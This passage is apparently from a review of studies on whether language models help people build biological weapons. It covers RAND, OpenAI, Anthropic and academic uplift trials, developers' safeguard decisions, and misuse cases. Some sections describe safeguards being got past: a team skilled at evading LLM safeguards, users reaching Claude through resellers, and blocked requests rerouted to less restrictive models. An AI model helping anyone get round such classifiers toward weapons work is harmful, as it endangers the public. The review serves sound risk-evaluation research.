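Another approach is to have the model do the work and then check the result. Lee and colleagues tried this in June 2026 with LLM agents that operated two biological tools. Four of the 2025 report's seven authors worked on the study. A program checked the number or file that each agent produced, and in one task the number had to be within 0.01 of the right answer. Agents got no credit in these checks for describing the work fluently. However, the method only works when a computer can verify the output, and a written laboratory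 protocol has no such output until someone does the experiment.

Lee and colleagues used autograders only in a supporting role, with a jury of three LLMs reading the agents' transcripts for extra detail. The jury gave xAI's Grok low marks on many items because Grok wrote down so little of its reasoning. An agent graded this way may do a step properly and still lose the mark because it did not describe the step.

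Several leading commercial models refused some tasks or had them blocked by their developers' filters, so a low score could reflect a safeguard rather than a lack of ability. Lee and colleagues think their tests may underestimate the risk, because many attempts failed on a single mistake that a person watching might have corrected. They also ran no comparison with people working on their own, so they could not measure uplift.

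## Whether AI models help people build biological weapons

An autograder cannot measure uplift, because that requires trials with human participants. The best-known early trials found no clear benefit. Later trials have produced conflicting results, and AI developers have added safeguards before the question has been settled.

### The early trials

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, tested LLMs from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers each played a group that wanted to carry out a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, which ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed LLMs. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task.

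Four experts in biology and four in security scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met for two days, heard the reasons for the highest and lowest scores, and then scored again. Mouton and colleagues combined the biology and operations scores into a viability score using the geometric mean, the square root of their product, which a low score on either side pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. One team got 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was √(4.50 × 1.25), or 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

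| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| **Average** | **3.52** | **3.64** | **2.96** |

Teams with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. If LLMs made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. No plan reached the satisfactory range. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. Mouton and colleagues add that only 36 of roughly 210,000 recorded terrorist attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. Such attacks seem to be hard for reasons a chatbot may not address.

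The sample was too small to show that LLMs had no effect. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so an average benefit of up to three-quarters of a point would also fit the data. Who was on a team seemed to matter more. An extra team that was skilled at getting around LLM safeguards earned the highest score, 5.24, and an extra team with little knowledge of biology or LLMs earned the lowest, 1.25. The high score came mainly from careful reading of scientific papers. Only four experts scored that team, and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

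OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Each participant answered five questions about different stages of making a biological threat, usually in about three hours, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

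On 10-point scales, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. It raised their average completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41, respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant, and GPT-4 did not save time. OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift", and acknowledged that a trial of 100 people could detect only very large effects.

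Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to a statistical correction OpenAI had applied. Researchers use such corrections when they test many outcomes, because a few would otherwise look significant by chance. Without the correction, OpenAI's results would have been statistically significant. Walsh also pointed out that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so the scores did not reflect partial progress. The trial is better read as weak evidence that the model helped slightly than as evidence that it did not help.

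Many people drew the more reassuring conclusion. In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology judged that LLMs did not significantly increase the risk, because they added nothing to what was already online. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* took a similar view of the models available at the end of 2024.

### The argument that models already raise the risk

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that such reassurance is false. RAND published the paper on December 31, 2025. Gebauer, who often co-authors with McKelvey, is not an author of this paper.

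In the paper, Brent and McKelvey mainly dispute the belief that the need for tacit knowledge keeps untrained people from making biological weapons. They start with a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and with past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. From these examples they identify what a technical project needs to succeed, and they argue that an LLM can put those things into words. They also questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They found the guidance accurate and concluded that models can already guide "motivated users" to develop biological weapons.

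The word "motivated" matters because a trial measures the average result for paid volunteers, but an attack might need only one unusually determined person. If that person can learn from written advice, a small average effect is not very reassuring.

But nobody in this study followed the models' advice in a lab, and there was no comparison group with only the internet. The bomb-maker carried out his attack in 2011 without an LLM. His success counts against the idea that only trained people can do such work, but it also shows that a determined person can manage with other sources, so it is better evidence of danger than of uplift from LLMs. It is also a single case from chemistry, which requires different manual skills from growing a virus.

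### Precaution by developers

AI developers have had to act while this argument continues. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not determined that the model needed them. The company's policy requires stronger protection when it cannot show that a model is far enough below a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require the ASL-3 safeguards. These include classifiers, which are programs that monitor questions and answers and block a narrow class of information about weapons. They also include more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

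Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the evidence behind the decision. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans. People with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures.

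Anthropic presents this as an update to the RAND result and attributes the difference to models having improved since 2023. That is plausible, but removing safeguards probably contributed too, since RAND's teams lost a lot of time to refusals.

Anthropic had also run a laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people did basic tasks. Claude gave no measurable benefit, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many think, but cautioned that the pilot was very small.

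OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent with the safeguards for its "High" level in biology. It said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to be cautious. In both cases, the company acted because it could not rule out the danger.

Anthropic has more recently made firmer judgments, using two capability levels. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as CB-1. It also placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced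 attackers. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities.

MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, objects that the decision rests mostly on evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Critics found the same weakness in the early null results. A handful of people is too few to support a confident finding of safety, whether by RAND or by a developer.

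### Two trials of novices

Two studies published in 2026 tested novices with similar models from mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, and reached very different results.

In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, few people completed the main series of tasks, with or without an LLM. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The LLMs had their safety classifiers switched off. The Frontier Model Forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio funded the trial. Anthropic had named them as its partners for a larger follow-up to its own pilot.

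The detailed results are more favorable to LLMs than the headline result. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet-only group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The LLM group also had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and more of its members completed each of the 22 intermediate steps except one. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that an LLM made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore looks more likely than none, and a very large one looks unlikely for novices like these.

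The trial was too small to answer its main question because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. At the completion rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks that they could complete at a computer. Ten people from non-scientific fields answered the written questions, switching between having LLMs and only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each typically did one longer task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

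LLM access raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87, but that range is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with LLM access. This gain is still large and exceeds the range that Hong and colleagues consider plausible for laboratory tasks, so chance probably does not explain all of the difference between the studies.

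A better explanation is that a novice can copy an LLM's answer to a written question, whereas in a laboratory the novice has to carry out the advice and notice when it goes wrong. On written questions, LLMs working alone often scored higher than novices using them. Hong and colleagues found that models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the harder laboratory tasks, and novices may not have known enough to catch the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching.

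A virus design task was an exception in the computer study. Everyone received the key scientific paper, and the people with LLMs did no better than those without (53% against 58%). Much of the benefit on other tasks may therefore have come from help finding the right information. This inference is tentative because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and some models refused to answer.

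Zhang and colleagues also report that LLM-assisted novices outscored experts on three of the four test sets where they could compare the two groups. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no LLM, so the comparison may make the novices look better than they were. Zhang and colleagues say that 89.6% of participants with LLMs gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. This is worrying, but some participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

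### Suspected misuse

Trials cannot show whether people outside the trials want this kind of help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. The scientists were working in places where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and reached it through resellers or disguised connections.

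In one case, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which could have made a virus spread more easily and escape immunity. The developer of the platform that the requests came from later sent such questions to other companies' less restrictive models. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how a flu virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models limited the researcher to weak ones for this work, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical.

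Claude Opus 5 gave much more help to a customer who wanted a grant application on how certain viruses evade the immune system. It drafted the whole application in about an hour. The remaining two cases concerned venoms and toxins. Anthropic's classifiers let most of that work through because the company designed them to keep novices away from known weapons.

Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. The published evidence does not establish that the scientists were developing weapons. The same experiments can serve vaccine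 research, and when Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

The cases show that trained scientists with access to laboratories want these models enough to evade controls. Nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without Claude, so the cases do not establish uplift in the sense that a trial measures. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and that it can no longer say this of current ones. For that reason, it restricts a wider range of biology questions on recent models such as Claude Fable 5.

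### Points of disagreement

Much of the dispute depends on which step people think is hardest for an attacker. Those who think it is finding and organizing information will take Anthropic's planning trials and the computer study as serious warnings, while those who think it is the laboratory work will give more weight to Hong and colleagues. Gebauer's grading report deals with written instructions, so it is relevant to the information step. Persaud and colleagues suggest that automated grading could reduce dependence on costly studies with human participants, but the gap between the two novice trials is a good reason to doubt that this applies to uplift.

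There is less evidence on trained people than on novices. In OpenAI's study, biologists gained more than students, but they also had a less restricted model, so their training may not explain the difference. Hong and colleagues think that experts may get more from LLMs because they can recognize bad advice and ask better questions. If so, a null result with novices is weak evidence about scientists like those in Anthropic's September cases. But those scientists also need less help. The grading report does not address this question, and the *Nature* article defines its concern by the scale of the possible harm, which either group could cause.

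Human trials are slow, so their results will usually describe models that developers have already replaced. Even the trials published in 2026 used models from the previous year, and the early RAND and OpenAI trials used older ones. This delay is the strongest argument for the approach that Gebauer and her co-authors took, because an evaluator can run an autograder on a new model soon after it appears. The delay also lends some support to the *Nature* article's request that governments move faster.

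People also disagree about what to conclude from a small trial that finds no benefit. Neither the early trials nor the laboratory trial ruled out a benefit large enough to matter if many people, or one very capable person, tried to misuse a model. But a company that cannot rule out a danger has not measured it either. Neither the *Nature* article nor the grading report estimates uplift, so a reader could accept both and still take either side.
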